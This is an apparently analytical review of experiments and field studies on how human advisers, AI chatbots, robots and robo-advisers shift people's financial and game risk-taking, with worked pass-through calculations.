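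Seon and Chung's participants gambled about as often on trials that no partner would see as they had before they learned about the partners. This suggests their own attitudes had not changed, although the influences of two opposite partners may have cancelled out. They may also have wanted to please whoever would see their choices. That motive was weaker in the experiment by Pan and colleagues, where participants were told only that future participants might see a record of their choices. The two experiments may therefore have produced different kinds of influence.

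### Advice to take risks

Explicit advice seems to have the opposite asymmetry. In *Followers of financial advisors favor risky advice* (2024), Sun, Gibbert and colleagues report that investors follow advice to take risks more readily than advice to avoid them. An earlier paper, *Are Financial Advisors Money Doctors or Charlatans?* (2016), details the experiments, which tested a theory by Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny that trusted advisers relieve investors' anxiety and so enable them to take more risk.

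In the first experiment, 721 people recruited online chose between two boxes 100 times. One box always paid the same amount, while the other's payoff varied widely. Participants had to learn this from the results, but most could click on an adviser, who recommended one of the boxes. The odds of choosing the risky box were five times as high after bold advice as before it, and the odds of choosing the safe box were 2.8 times as high after cautious advice. Someone who had chosen each box half the time would then choose the risky box 83% of the time after bold advice, or the safe box 73% of the time after cautious advice. Bold advice had the stronger effect even when the safe box paid more on average.

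The two recommendations differed in what they claimed about the payoffs as well as in how much risk they advised. The bold adviser claimed that the risky box paid more in the long run, which was true in only one of the experiment's three versions. The cautious adviser promised a secure payoff but made no claim about the long run. Participants who followed the bold advice may therefore have changed their beliefs about the payoffs without changing their attitude to risk.

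A second experiment, with 387 people, compared advice that gave reasons with a bare instruction to choose one of the boxes:

| Advice | Odds of choosing the recommended box, after advice compared with before |
|---|---|
| Bold, with reasons | 10.5 times as high |
| Bold, without reasons | no detectable change |
| Cautious, with reasons | 2.1 times as high |
| Cautious, without reasons | 3.2 times as high |

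Only the cautious advice worked without reasons, which is closer to what Pan and colleagues found. The reasons given for the bold advice included an assurance that anyone who lost a large amount would earn it back by sticking with the risky box. The published paper also reports that people preferred bold advice only when the advice and explanations were high quality.

Participants were also learning from their results, which confounds these comparisons. If a few bad losses led people to avoid the risky box, their choices would become more cautious over the 100 rounds. That would make cautious advice look more effective than it was and bold advice look less effective, which could explain some of the difference in the bare-instruction groups.

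The two lines of research therefore conflict less than they seem to. Pan and colleagues showed participants the odds but not the outcomes, and gave them no reason to think the other person was better informed. Sun, Gibbert and colleagues showed the outcomes but not the odds, and provided someone called an adviser, whose claims could fill a gap in what participants knew. The reasons or the unknown payoffs, rather than the difference between watching and being advised, could explain the different results. Researchers could test this by presenting the same gambles, with stated odds, as either another person's choices or that person's recommendations, and adding reasons to half of each.

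### Advisers and their clients

The best field evidence that advisers influence how much risk people take comes from Canada. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014; published in *The Journal of Finance* in 2017) studied 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients at three firms between 1999 and 2012. The clients' own traits, including risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, income and financial knowledge, explained 13.1% of the variation in the share of their portfolios held in equities. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 31.6%.

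An adviser at the 75th percentile put similar clients into portfolios with 20 percentage points more in equities than an adviser at the 25th percentile did. The difference in equity share between clients with "low to moderate" and "high" risk tolerance was about the same size. Advisers also had a large influence on how much of the equity portfolio was held in Canadian companies, a choice that has little to do with risk tolerance. Client traits explained 3.6% of the variation in that choice, and adding the adviser's identity raised the figure to 27.9%.

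These figures could be misleading if similar clients tend to choose the same adviser. A cautious client might look for a cautious adviser, or go to the one her equally cautious sister uses. Clients of the same adviser would then hold similar portfolios even if the adviser had no influence on them, and the adviser's apparent effect would reflect client traits that the firm's questionnaire had missed.

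Foerster and colleagues studied clients who changed advisers because the old one had retired, died or left the business. Comparing what the same client bought with each adviser removes the effect of any client trait that stays constant. They counted only new investments, because early-withdrawal fees can lock a client into an old adviser's choices. Stable differences between clients explained 31.3% of the variation in the share of new investments that went into equities, and adding the advisers' identities raised this to 47.5%.

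Some sorting could remain, because a client whose attitude has changed might choose a new adviser to match. But her attitude would have to change at about the time her old adviser happened to leave, which is less likely than her having been cautious all along. The adviser's identity also mattered about as much among advisers with varied clients as among those whose clients were alike.

More than half of the advisers had their own investments at the firm. For every ten percentage points more that an adviser held in equities, their clients held about 2.5 points more, after controlling for the clients' traits. If the adviser's own attitude explained the whole link, transfer would be about 0.25. The resemblance was somewhat weaker between the European private bankers and their real clients in Baeckström and Matkovskyy's study.

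Advisers' own portfolios explain only a small part of the differences between them, since a statistical model that included their equity shares accounted for 14.9% of the variation. Commissions may explain some of the rest. Advisers aged 60 or over put about ten percentage points more of their clients' portfolios in equities than the youngest advisers did, but did not hold more equities themselves. Equity funds pay higher commissions, and *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015) found that advisers sometimes make trades that serve only their own interests.

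*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2017), a later version of that paper, found that most advisers invest much as they advise. They trade often, chase past returns and prefer expensive, actively managed funds. They continue to do so after leaving the industry, when they no longer have clients, which suggests that they don't buy what they recommend just to reassure clients.

These habits suggest that advisers pass on sincere beliefs about what makes money. Such beliefs could also explain the link between the proportions of equities in advisers' and clients' portfolios, since an adviser who expects high returns from equities will recommend more of them to everyone. Advisers' stated risk tolerance comes closer to measuring attitude, and Foerster and colleagues found that more risk-tolerant advisers put roughly five percentage points more of their clients' money into equities.

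Having an adviser at all may also increase risk-taking. In 2000, regulators announced stricter rules for advisers everywhere in Canada except Quebec, and the share of households using an adviser then fell by about four percentage points relative to Quebec. Foerster and colleagues use this change to estimate that an adviser raises a household's equity share by 30 percentage points. The estimate is fragile because it implies that the average equity share outside Quebec fell by only about 1.2 points relative to Quebec. Stock prices were falling sharply in those years, and a gap of that size could have arisen if Quebec households reacted slightly differently from other Canadians.

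### What carries over to an AI adviser

Someone who asks an assistant about her savings gets a recommendation, usually with reasons, but she rarely watches the assistant gamble. Her situation is therefore closer to the experiments by Sun, Gibbert and colleagues than to the contagion experiments. They found that reasons made bold advice far more persuasive. Contagion would matter more if she let an assistant trade for her and watched what it bought.

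People also seem to pick up risk attitudes from artificial agents. *Does the risk-taking behaviour of a group influence individual risk-taking behaviour?* (2025) found that people took more risk in a balloon game when virtual agents did so, and that the effect grew with the number of agents. Participants waited longer before stopping but burst fewer balloons, so they may have been learning from the agents when to stop as well as copying their risk-taking. Pan and colleagues could tell participants that the people they watched had no special knowledge, but few people would believe that of an AI model, so an assistant's boldness is more likely to change what people believe about the odds.

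The Canadian results may overstate how closely people would follow a chatbot. The advisers in that study placed the trades once the client agreed, whereas a chatbot's user usually has to buy the fund herself.

Sorting should be less of a problem with AI, because people are more likely to use the assistant that came with their phone or their job than to look for one that shares their attitude to risk. And when a company replaces a model, all of the model's users get a new adviser at once, much like the Canadian clients whose advisers retired.

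Far more people can share an AI adviser than a human one. The 20-point gap between the Canadian advisers at the 25th and 75th percentiles corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 points, if their leanings follow a normal distribution. The true figure is probably lower, because estimates for advisers with few clients are noisy. If 5,920 advisers had independent leanings of this size and equal numbers of clients, their leanings would mostly cancel out and the average portfolio would typically be off by only about 0.2 points, compared with about 15 points if a single model with a typical leaning advised all the same clients.

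## Experiments that gave people bold or cautious AI advice

Measuring pass-through directly requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to receive bold or cautious advice. Few researchers have run one with AI advice about risk. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with an experiment on how 400 South Korean employees would invest a pension.

### The pension experiment

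The participants were aged 35 to 55 and belonged to workplace plans in which employees choose the investments and bear the risk, so the task resembled a decision they already faced. Each divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. A table listed each product's past returns, risk grade and volatility (the standard deviation of its returns). The safest product guaranteed the money invested, and the most volatile had a standard deviation of 28%.

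Participants then saw the table again with two new columns, one showing their own allocation and the other showing a recommendation from what the researchers described only as an AI system. With both columns visible, they chose a final allocation.

Half of them, picked at random, saw a portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and half saw one from GPT-4o, both OpenAI models available in spring 2024. The researchers had given the two models the same product table and the same prompt, which asked for high returns and reduced volatility. The resulting portfolios were very different:

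| | Conservative portfolio (GPT-4o) | Aggressive portfolio (GPT-4 Turbo) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk products | 40% | 20% |
| Products graded high or very high risk | 20% | 60% |
| Number of products held | 10 | 7 |
| Expected return per year | 2.9% | 6.0% |
| Volatility | 3.3% | 9.6% |

The volatility figures rest on Choi and colleagues' assumption that the products' returns are unrelated to one another. Participants' own first portfolios had an average volatility of about 7.5%, between those of the two recommendations.

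Half the participants in each group also read a short explanation of the recommended portfolio. Everyone could earn a bonus of between 500 and 30,000 won (at most about 22 US dollars), based on a computer simulation of how their final portfolio would grow until they turned 60. Riskier portfolios therefore made the bonus higher on average but less predictable.

### Pass-through across eleven products

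When advice is a single number, such as the percentage to hold in shares, pass-through is easy to calculate. Here each recommendation was a list of eleven percentages. Choi and colleagues turned the comparison back into a single number by drawing a straight line, or axis, from the conservative portfolio C to the aggressive portfolio A. They then worked out how far along it each participant's portfolio p lay:

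position of p = (A − C) · (p − C) / |A − C|²

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. |A − C|² is the sum of the squared differences between the two recommendations. The conservative portfolio is at position 0 and the aggressive one is at position 1.

The aggressive portfolio held 25 percentage points more of Product 11 than the conservative one and 10 points less of Product 1. The squared differences across all eleven products add up to 1,350. Someone who moved 10% of the balance from Product 1 to Product 11 would move along the axis by (−10 × −10 + 25 × 10) / 1,350 = 0.26. Moving the same amount from Product 1 to Product 2 would not change their position, because the aggressive portfolio also held 10 points less of Product 2. A portfolio can lie beyond either end of the axis. For example, putting everything in Product 1 gives a position of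 −0.44.

Pass-through is the average final position of the people who received the aggressive advice minus that of the people who received the conservative advice. If everyone had adopted the recommendation they received, pass-through would be 1 − 0 = 1. If everyone had ignored it, pass-through would be close to 0, because people were assigned to the two groups at random and the groups would have had about the same average.

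By chance, one group may still start with slightly bolder portfolios. Choi and colleagues adjusted for this with a regression, which in simplified form is

final position = α + ρ × first position + τ × aggressive advice + error

where "aggressive advice" is 1 for people who received that recommendation and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient τ is the pass-through. The estimate was 0.368, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.303 to 0.433, and it hardly changed when the researchers used each person's change in position instead (0.372) or added personal characteristics such as gender and attitude to AI (0.364). If the same share applied to the two assistants that recommended 40% and 70% in shares, their clients would end up 11 points apart.

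A further check showed that people responded to the advice they saw. Changes in each product's share followed the gap between the participant's first allocation and the recommendation on the screen, with a coefficient of 0.369. The coefficient was 0.001 for the gap between the first allocation and the recommendation the other group saw.

### How much risk passed through

The axis measures similarity to the advice, which isn't quite the same as risk. Products 10 and 11 are about equally volatile, but moving 10% of the balance from Product 1 into Product 10 changes the position by only 0.04, compared with 0.26 for Product 11. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for separate features of the portfolios:

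| Feature | Gap between the two recommendations | Gap between final portfolios | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility (percentage points) | 6.3 | 2.1 | 0.34 |
| Expected return (percentage points) | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.39 |
| Share in low-risk products (points) | −20 | −7.7 | 0.39 |
| Share in high- and very-high-risk products (points) | 40 | 13.7 | 0.34 |
| Number of products held | −3 | −0.8 | 0.28 |

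The difference of 2.1 points in volatility is more than a quarter of the average volatility that participants chose for themselves.

The Sharpe ratio, which measures expected return per unit of risk, did not detectably change. It is a portfolio's expected return above that of a safe asset, divided by its volatility. With Product 1 as the safe asset, the ratio is (5.98 − 0.83) / 9.58 = 0.54 for the aggressive portfolio and (2.85 − 0.83) / 3.32 = 0.61 for the conservative one. Final portfolios in the aggressive group had a ratio 0.012 higher than those in the conservative group, a difference well within the range of chance. Choi and colleagues conclude that the advice changed how much risk people took but did not improve their expected return per unit of risk.

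We can learn little about AI advice in general from that conclusion, because neither recommendation was much more efficient than the other. Their efficiency ranking reverses if the products have a modest correlation of 0.2 with one another. But the similarity is useful for studying risk attitudes, because people choosing between the two recommendations were largely choosing how much risk to take. If one portfolio had been plainly better, people could have followed it for that reason alone, as they could in the earlier experiment in which a chatbot promoted one of two index funds.

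The written explanation did not clearly change pass-through, which was 0.41 with it and 0.32 without it. Chance could explain this gap (p = 0.18), but the data are also compatible with an effect of up to about 0.2. The explanations contained little argument for taking more or less risk. Participants who received the aggressive portfolio read that "a balanced portfolio was constructed", and the text for the conservative portfolio also referred to balance. Neither explanation included a promise that people would earn back their losses, which the bold adviser made in the experiments by Sun, Gibbert and colleagues.

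### Whether people followed caution more than boldness

Choi and colleagues found no detectable difference in how closely people followed the aggressive and conservative recommendations, and their volatility figures are consistent with this. Among participants who changed their portfolios, volatility rose by about 0.9 points after the aggressive advice and fell by about 1.6 points after the conservative advice. Across all participants, including those who changed nothing, the average shifts were roughly 0.75 and 1.3 points. People started about 2.1 points below the aggressive portfolio and 4.2 points above the conservative one, so on average they moved about 36% of the way to the aggressive portfolio and 31% of the way to the conservative one.

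The conservative advice changed volatility more, mainly because it was further from participants' starting points. Together, the two recommendations slightly lowered average risk-taking, although one was much bolder than most participants' own choices.

These shares would be misleading if people tend to become more cautious whenever they reconsider a portfolio. The experiment could not test for this because it had no group that revised its choices without advice. Pass-through does not have this problem, since the tendency would affect both advised groups and cancel out in the comparison.

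### Three different weights

The experiment produced three averages that could be mistaken for measures of the same thing. Of the 400 participants, 323 (81%) changed their allocation, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. The people who changed gave the advice an average weight of 0.51. Counting the other 77 as zero lowers the average to 0.41, close to the 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found across earlier advice experiments. Average pass-through was lower still, at 0.368.

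The first two differ only in whether they include people who changed nothing. The gap between 0.41 and 0.368 arises because weight on advice divides each person's movement by their own distance from the recommendation, so someone who was already close counts as much as someone who was far away. Suppose one saver is 10 points from the advice and adopts it completely, while another is 40 points away and moves 4. Their weights are 1 and 0.1, an average of 0.55, but together they moved only 14 of the 50 points, or 0.28. Pass-through is more like the second calculation because it depends on how far apart the final portfolios are.

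People also made changes that the advice had not suggested. The researchers split each revision into a part that pointed straight at the recommended portfolio and a part at right angles to it, and calculated the weight on advice from the first part alone:

weight on advice = directedness × (length of revision / distance to the advice)

Directedness is 1 for a revision aimed exactly at the recommendation, 0 for one at right angles to that direction, and negative for one that moves away. It averaged 0.65, and a typical revision was about three-quarters as long as the distance to the advice. Changes at right angles to a person's path toward the advice don't affect the weight, but they can affect pass-through by shifting the portfolio along the axis between the two recommendations. Some of the gap may also be due to chance, since 0.41 lies inside the confidence interval for pass-through.

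Pass-through is the right figure for predicting how far apart two assistants' clients will end up. The weights are more useful for understanding how individuals respond, but they hide large differences between people. People who later named the AI recommendation as their most important source of information moved much closer to it than others did. Those who mistakenly believed that their first portfolio offered both a higher return and lower risk than the recommended one moved the least. About 27% of participants believed their portfolio was better in both respects, but only 3% were right.

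The mistaken participants moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the rest. They changed their portfolios by as much as other people did, but less of the change went in the recommended direction. The researchers asked about this belief after the final choice, so the result doesn't establish that overconfidence led people to reject the advice. Someone who had just rejected it could have overstated the merits of her own portfolio to justify the decision.

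### From different advice to different attitudes

The experiment shows that people who receive bolder AI advice choose riskier portfolios than people who receive more cautious advice. It measures pass-through but not expression, because nobody tested how much risk GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o would take in their own choices. Choi and colleagues are careful to treat the two portfolios as different pieces of advice, not as a comparison of the models.

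The portfolios are weak evidence of a stable difference in attitude. The researchers asked each model the same question 100 times and used its most common answer. GPT-4 Turbo gave that answer 32 times and GPT-4o only 16 times. A person who asked GPT-4o once would therefore probably have received a different portfolio, and the published results don't show how much riskier or safer it might have been.

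The mix of products also suggests that the two recommendations reflected different beliefs about the products as well as, perhaps, different appetites for risk. In the textbook model of investing, two people with the same beliefs hold risky products in the same relative proportions, and the more cautious one simply puts more money in the safe product. The conservative portfolio, however, put 10% in each of Products 5 and 6, while the aggressive one left both out and favoured Products 8 and 11.

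The estimate of 0.368 may not carry over to real pensions. Participants had no savings at stake, and even the worst outcome of the simulation left them with a small bonus. With a real balance, they might have studied the advice more carefully or found it harder to abandon a plan they had held for years. The advice was also unusually easy to follow because it covered every available product and appeared beside the participant's own figures just before the final choice. But participants could not question the recommendation or ask for a better one, and the system could not argue for it. The chatbot that promoted index funds could argue for its recommendation, and pass-through there was about 0.5.

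Participants also received advice only once, and the researchers did not test them again, so the experiment can't show whether anyone became more willing to take risks. A person could move 10% of a hypothetical pension into Product 11 because an AI recommended it, then make the same decisions as before about insurance, her mortgage or next year's contributions.

### A chatbot and the bomb task

A smaller experiment used a game that measures risk attitude more directly. In a master's thesis at the Católica university in Lisbon, Bagnari de Seabra (2024), in *AI and Decision-Making Under Risk*, used a version of the Bomb Risk Elicitation Task. Players see 64 cards and decide how many to turn over. Each card is worth 20 cents, but one of them is the "bomb", and turning it over loses everything. The average payoff from k cards is

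0.20 × k × (64 − k) / 64

which is highest, at €3.20, when k is 32. A risk-neutral player therefore chooses 32, a cautious one fewer and a bold one more. Everyone played two rounds for the chance of winning their earnings in a raffle. Half the players could discuss the decision with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Its instructions were to ask about the user's risk preference and then give rational advice that suited it.

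| | Without chatbot | With chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average cards, first round | 26.2 | 28.0 |
| Average cards, second round | 23.4 | 28.4 |
| Chose exactly 32, first round | 9% | 25% |
| Chose exactly 32, second round | 5% | 25% |

The overall difference between the groups in the number of cards narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). However, the gap widened from the first round to the second, and that change was significant (p = 0.015). In the group without a chatbot, people who had hit the bomb in the first round became more cautious in the second, while people with a chatbot did not.

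The most striking result is how many people chose exactly 32 cards. They may have become more willing to take risks, or they may have learned from the chatbot that 32 had the highest average payoff. Someone who already wanted to earn as much as possible on average, but couldn't work out the best number, would then choose 32 without any change in their attitude to risk. Words such as "expected" and "strategy" were common in the conversations of players who chose 32. People may also feel less responsible for a risky choice when they share it with an AI, as the thesis proposes, but the questionnaire meant to test this was too unreliable to show whether they do.

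The sample also has weaknesses. Of 301 volunteers who started, mostly recruited on social media and by word of mouth, only 145 finished. Bagnari de Seabra then excluded seven as outliers because they had chosen more than 52 cards, the boldest choices in the experiment. Six of the seven were in the group without a chatbot, so leaving them out made that group look more cautious. The published gap between the groups, averaged over both rounds, is 3.4 cards, but the thesis's totals imply a gap of only about 2 with those seven included.

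A larger and cleaner version of this study would show how having a chatbot that tries to adapt to them affects people's risk-taking. It still couldn't test whether an AI's risk attitude transfers, because all the chatbots had the same instructions and no group received deliberately bolder or more cautious advice.

### Robots that urge and robots that warn

Researchers studying robots have varied the direction of advice, though more crudely. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, players pump up a balloon on a screen and earn a penny for each pump. They can collect the money at any time, but lose it if the balloon bursts first. Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues, in *The Robot Made Me Do It* (2021), had 180 psychology students inflate 30 balloons each. Some played alone, some with a silent humanoid robot in the room, and some with a robot that urged them on with remarks such as "Why did you stop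 pumping?"

The median number of pumps in the group with the urging robot was 1.23 times that of the group playing alone. The silent robot made almost no difference, so the effect came from what the robot said, not its presence. Students who played alone pumped less after a balloon burst, but those with the urging robot did not, much like the card players with a chatbot.

The urging also happened to be good advice. A balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump up to 128, so a player who planned to stop at k pumps earned k × (128 − k) / 128 pence on average. The best plan was to stop at 64 pumps, and the robot encouraged students who stopped before 50. Those who listened earned about 20% more than the students who played alone. They may have learned from the robot, and from playing on, that they had been stopping too early.

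A follow-up with 172 students did not reproduce the effect. *Robots to the Rescue* (Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues, 2025) compared an urging robot with no robot and with a discouraging robot, which told students they were risking too much. Students with the urging robot pumped about as often as those playing alone, with a confidence interval from 14% fewer pumps to 8% more. Those with the discouraging robot pumped about 37% less and earned about 36% less. Students who had a more favourable impression of the discouraging robot pumped less. This time, bursts did not affect the groups differently.

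Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2023) found the same asymmetry in *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence*, which tested 113 teenagers with talking figures on a screen. Discouragement lowered the number of pumps by about a tenth compared with playing alone, but encouragement did not raise it. Whether the figure looked like a robot or a person made no difference.

In this game, warnings have had a more reliable effect than encouragement. There are several possible reasons why the pension experiment found no such difference. A robot that repeatedly interrupts a student to say stop is more like a nagging companion than a financial adviser. It also never recommends a specific number of pumps, so the weight students give its advice can't be calculated from how far they move toward it. And students can obey a warning effortlessly by collecting the money, while obeying encouragement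 means continuing and risking a burst.

The follow-up offers limited evidence about attitudes. After the game, students rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 7. The average was 3.52 with both the urging robot and the discouraging one, although the two groups had just behaved very differently. The robots seem to have changed what students did in the game without changing how they saw themselves. However, a single question is a crude measure, and the ratings were only weakly related to behaviour in the game. Students who had played alone rated themselves higher, at 4.07. Gummerum and colleagues attribute this to chance in the random assignment, but since the question came after the game, the robots may have affected the answers.

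Most participants in the two student experiments were women in their late teens or early twenties, and the robots recited fixed lines. Nobody has shown that a written recommendation from a language model would have the same effect.

### Other tests of AI advice about risk

Bagnari de Seabra reviews several experiments, most of which varied the adviser and not the boldness of the advice. In one, by Folomeeva and colleagues, people trading stocks took more risk after a recommendation they believed came from an AI than after one from an "expert trader", but only when they agreed with the recommendation. In a basketball betting game by Elder and colleagues, people took more risk with an unreliable AI than with a reliable one. Experiments like these can show that the source of advice matters, but not whether a bold adviser makes people bolder.

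*Decision-Making under Algorithmic Recommendation*, a trial registered by Listo (2023), has a more useful comparison. It first measures each person's risk preferences, then gives some people recommendations based on those preferences and others random recommendations or none. Random advice is sometimes bolder and sometimes more cautious than the person's own preferences, so the trial could estimate how much advice shifts people's choices depending on how far it is from those preferences. The registration gives no results.

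The advice in the charity chats that Maier and colleagues studied hardly differed between advisers, so the null result from those chats does not contradict the pension experiment.

### When good answers do not reach the decision

A study of medical advice shows how much can be lost when people have to get a recommendation through conversation. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care, with options ranging from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

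When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of urgency in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right urgency in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better on either measure than people without an assigned model.

Part of the loss happened before the models gave any advice, because users often left out important symptoms. The model then answered a different question from the one the researchers had asked it. Small differences in wording could also change the reply greatly. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

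Problems also arose after the model replied. It might mention the right condition along with several others, and the user then had to decide which one to believe. That is hard for someone who cannot tell a migraine from a brain haemorrhage. In the pension experiment, by contrast, the models had all the relevant facts about the products, and each participant received one complete recommendation.

The results for urgency are less dramatic than those for diagnosis. Even with full information, the models chose the right urgency only 56.3% of the time, so users' accuracy would have risen by only about 12 percentage points if they had always followed the models' direct answers. The experiment can't measure pass-through, because the researchers did not assign people to advice that differed in a known way. The participants were also imagining someone else's symptoms. A person in real pain might describe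 their symptoms more fully, or be too frightened to ignore a warning.

A model's general caution might reach users through such conversations more reliably than its medical knowledge does. The model needs the right details from the user to recognise a particular illness, but it can suggest seeing a doctor "to be safe" after almost any description. If one model did this more often than another, their users could differ in how readily they sought care, even if neither group got better at judging what was wrong. Bean and colleagues scored whether decisions were correct, so their main results do not show whether this happened.

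## Algorithmic financial advice in use, and the difference between information and attitude

Robo-advisers provide some evidence of how far an algorithm can change the risks people take with their own savings, which experiments with hypothetical pensions and small bonuses cannot show. These automated services recommend or manage an investment portfolio, and brokerages were offering them to clients by 2015. They follow fixed rules and don't hold open conversations, so they are only a rough guide to AI assistants.

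### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

A robo-adviser usually starts by asking a client about her goals, how long she can invest and how willing she is to take risks. It uses her answers to place her in a category, gives her that category's portfolio, and trades occasionally to keep her holdings close to it. Firms publish few of the details. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem by building their own algorithm for an online experiment run through the University of Essex.

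They had 1,000 people in the UK each choose one of five lotteries with two equally likely prizes, where 800 points were worth £1. From each choice they inferred γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. They then calculated how much of her money a person with that γ should keep in a cash-like asset during a ten-week investment game:

| Prizes in the chosen lottery | Average prize | γ | Cash in weeks 1–3 | Cash in weeks 4–10 |
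|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 or 760 | 760 | 3 | 98% | 93% |
| 640 or 900 | 770 | 2 | 97% | 89% |
| 560 or 1,040 | 800 | 0.8 | 92% | 76% |
| 320 or 1,440 | 880 | 0.2 | 66% | 19% |
| 40 or 1,660 | 850 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The recommendations were very cautious in the first three weeks because the only risky asset available then lost 90% of its value two-thirds of the time. From week 4, participants could spread their money over two risky assets that did well at different times.

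The algorithm adapts its advice to the client, but its designers' choices also have a large effect on that advice. A risk-neutral client would choose the lottery with the highest average prize, which pays either 320 or 1,440 points. People with a γ from about −0.1 to 0.5 would pick that lottery, and the algorithm assigns them all the middle value, 0.2. It would therefore recommend that she keep 66% in cash for the first three weeks, although the best portfolio for a truly risk-neutral person contains no cash. If the designers had used a γ of 0 instead, the same lottery choice would have produced a far riskier portfolio.

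Commercial services make similar decisions that clients don't see. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) describes a service from the American fund manager Vanguard that puts each client on one of five "glide paths", schedules that adjust the mix of shares and bonds as the client's goal approaches. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) studies a tool from an Indian brokerage that looked by default for the mix of stocks with the highest Sharpe ratio, or return per unit of risk. Clients could ask for a particular level of risk instead, but did so less than 5% of the time. Two clients with the same stocks would therefore usually have received the same recommendation, even if one was more willing to take risks.

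### What happened to investors' risk-taking

Two more studies follow people investing their own money. *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) examines what happened when a large American robo-adviser lowered the minimum needed to open an account. A UC San Diego brief identifies the company as Wealthfront. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2026) examines a large French employee savings plan that offered its members robo-advice.

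| Study | Comparison | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| D'Acunto and colleagues | The same clients before they used the tool | Volatility fell by about 2 percentage points a year relative to the market |
| D'Acunto and colleagues, second comparison | Clients who missed a phone call promoting the tool | No detectable change in volatility |
| Rossi and Utkus | The same investors before they joined | Average share in equities rose from 56% to 59%, and volatility fell from 9.3% to 7.8% |
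| Reher and Sokolinski | Wealthy households, which could already afford the old minimum | Less wealthy households put more of their liquid assets into the stock market |
| Bianchi and Brière | Employees who looked into the service but did not sign up | Exposure to equities rose |

Robo-advice therefore has no single effect on risk-taking, and the reasons for the changes also differ.

The Indian tool dealt only in stocks, so it could reduce clients' risk only by spreading their money over a better mix of companies, not by moving it into bonds or cash. Clients who had held one or two stocks roughly doubled that number, and their portfolios' volatility fell the most. Clients with more than ten stocks ended up with slightly fewer. Someone who swaps one company's shares for shares in a dozen companies takes less risk, but may be just as willing to take risks as before.

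The fall in volatility is doubtful. People may start using a tool just when they were about to change their portfolios anyway, so D'Acunto and colleagues also looked at days when the brokerage's staff phoned clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who didn't pick up. The effect on the number of stocks followed the same pattern as before, but the effect on volatility disappeared. The two groups aren't quite comparable, because the first excludes clients who answered but declined to use the tool, while the second must include some who would have declined.

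The small rise in equities at Vanguard depends on which month before joining is used for comparison. Rossi and Utkus followed 55,202 people who had previously managed their own investments. Their average age was 64, and their median account balance was about $408,000. Many built up cash shortly before joining the advice service, so their portfolios were unusually safe a month beforehand. For the roughly 38,000 investors whose holdings could be matched to market data, the researchers also compared portfolios six months before and six months after joining. Between those dates, the expected return above a safe asset fell slightly, from 3.22% to 3.03%. Since they calculated expected returns from exposure to the world stock market, that exposure must have fallen slightly too.

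The average also doesn't show large changes in both directions. A year before joining, investors at the 10th percentile held 25% in equities and those at the 90th held 100%. Afterwards, the figures were 40% and 85%. Many cautious investors must have taken more risk, and many aggressive ones less. Much of the cash went into bonds. Return per unit of risk improved most for people who had held few equities.

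Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive because people chose when to join. But the service placed the trades itself once a client accepted its plan, so the new portfolios show what the algorithm recommended. They are much weaker evidence of what clients would have chosen after only reading its advice. Utkus worked for Vanguard until 2020.

The lower account minimum changed risk-taking for a different reason. Reher and Sokolinski found that middle-class investors joined in greater numbers but poor ones did not. An early draft of their work, *Democratizing Financial Advice* (2019), reports that households short of money shifted into the stock market, while wealthy ones did not respond. General enthusiasm for shares would probably have affected the wealthy too, so the most likely explanation is that some people already wanted this kind of investment and could now meet the minimum, without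 needing new information or a new attitude. The estimated benefit was moderate, and about three times as large for the middle-aged as for millennials.

Bianchi and Brière's comparison group is well chosen because everyone in it had shown some interest in robo-advice. According to Lambrecht and colleagues' summary of the study, employees who signed up rebalanced more and earned higher returns. But the comparison can't rule out that employees who signed up may already have been more willing to take risks than those who looked at the service and left.

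### Advice that people can ignore

Most of these services carry out the algorithm's recommendations automatically or let the client accept them with a click. A chatbot's user usually has to place the trades herself, and the Essex experiment shows how much this difference matters.

Of the 1,000 people who chose a lottery, 742 went on to the investment game, which gave each of them £50 to invest over ten weeks. The researchers paid 100 of them, drawn at random, whatever their portfolio was worth at the end. One group got no advice. Another saw the algorithm's recommendation each week but had to invest the money themselves. For the rest, the algorithm carried out its own recommendation unless the participant overruled it.

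| | No advice | Advice only | Advice carried out by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants holding only cash in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Money in an asset nobody should buy | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Weeks in which participants rebalanced in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Average loss from imperfect choices | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

One asset paid 120, 120 or 36 for every 100 invested, depending on which of three equally likely outcomes occurred. Nobody should have bought it, because a mix of the other assets would have paid 123, 123 or 42. Lambrecht and colleagues calculated each participant's loss from imperfect choices by subtracting the certainty equivalent of the portfolios she held from that of the best possible portfolios for someone with her γ.

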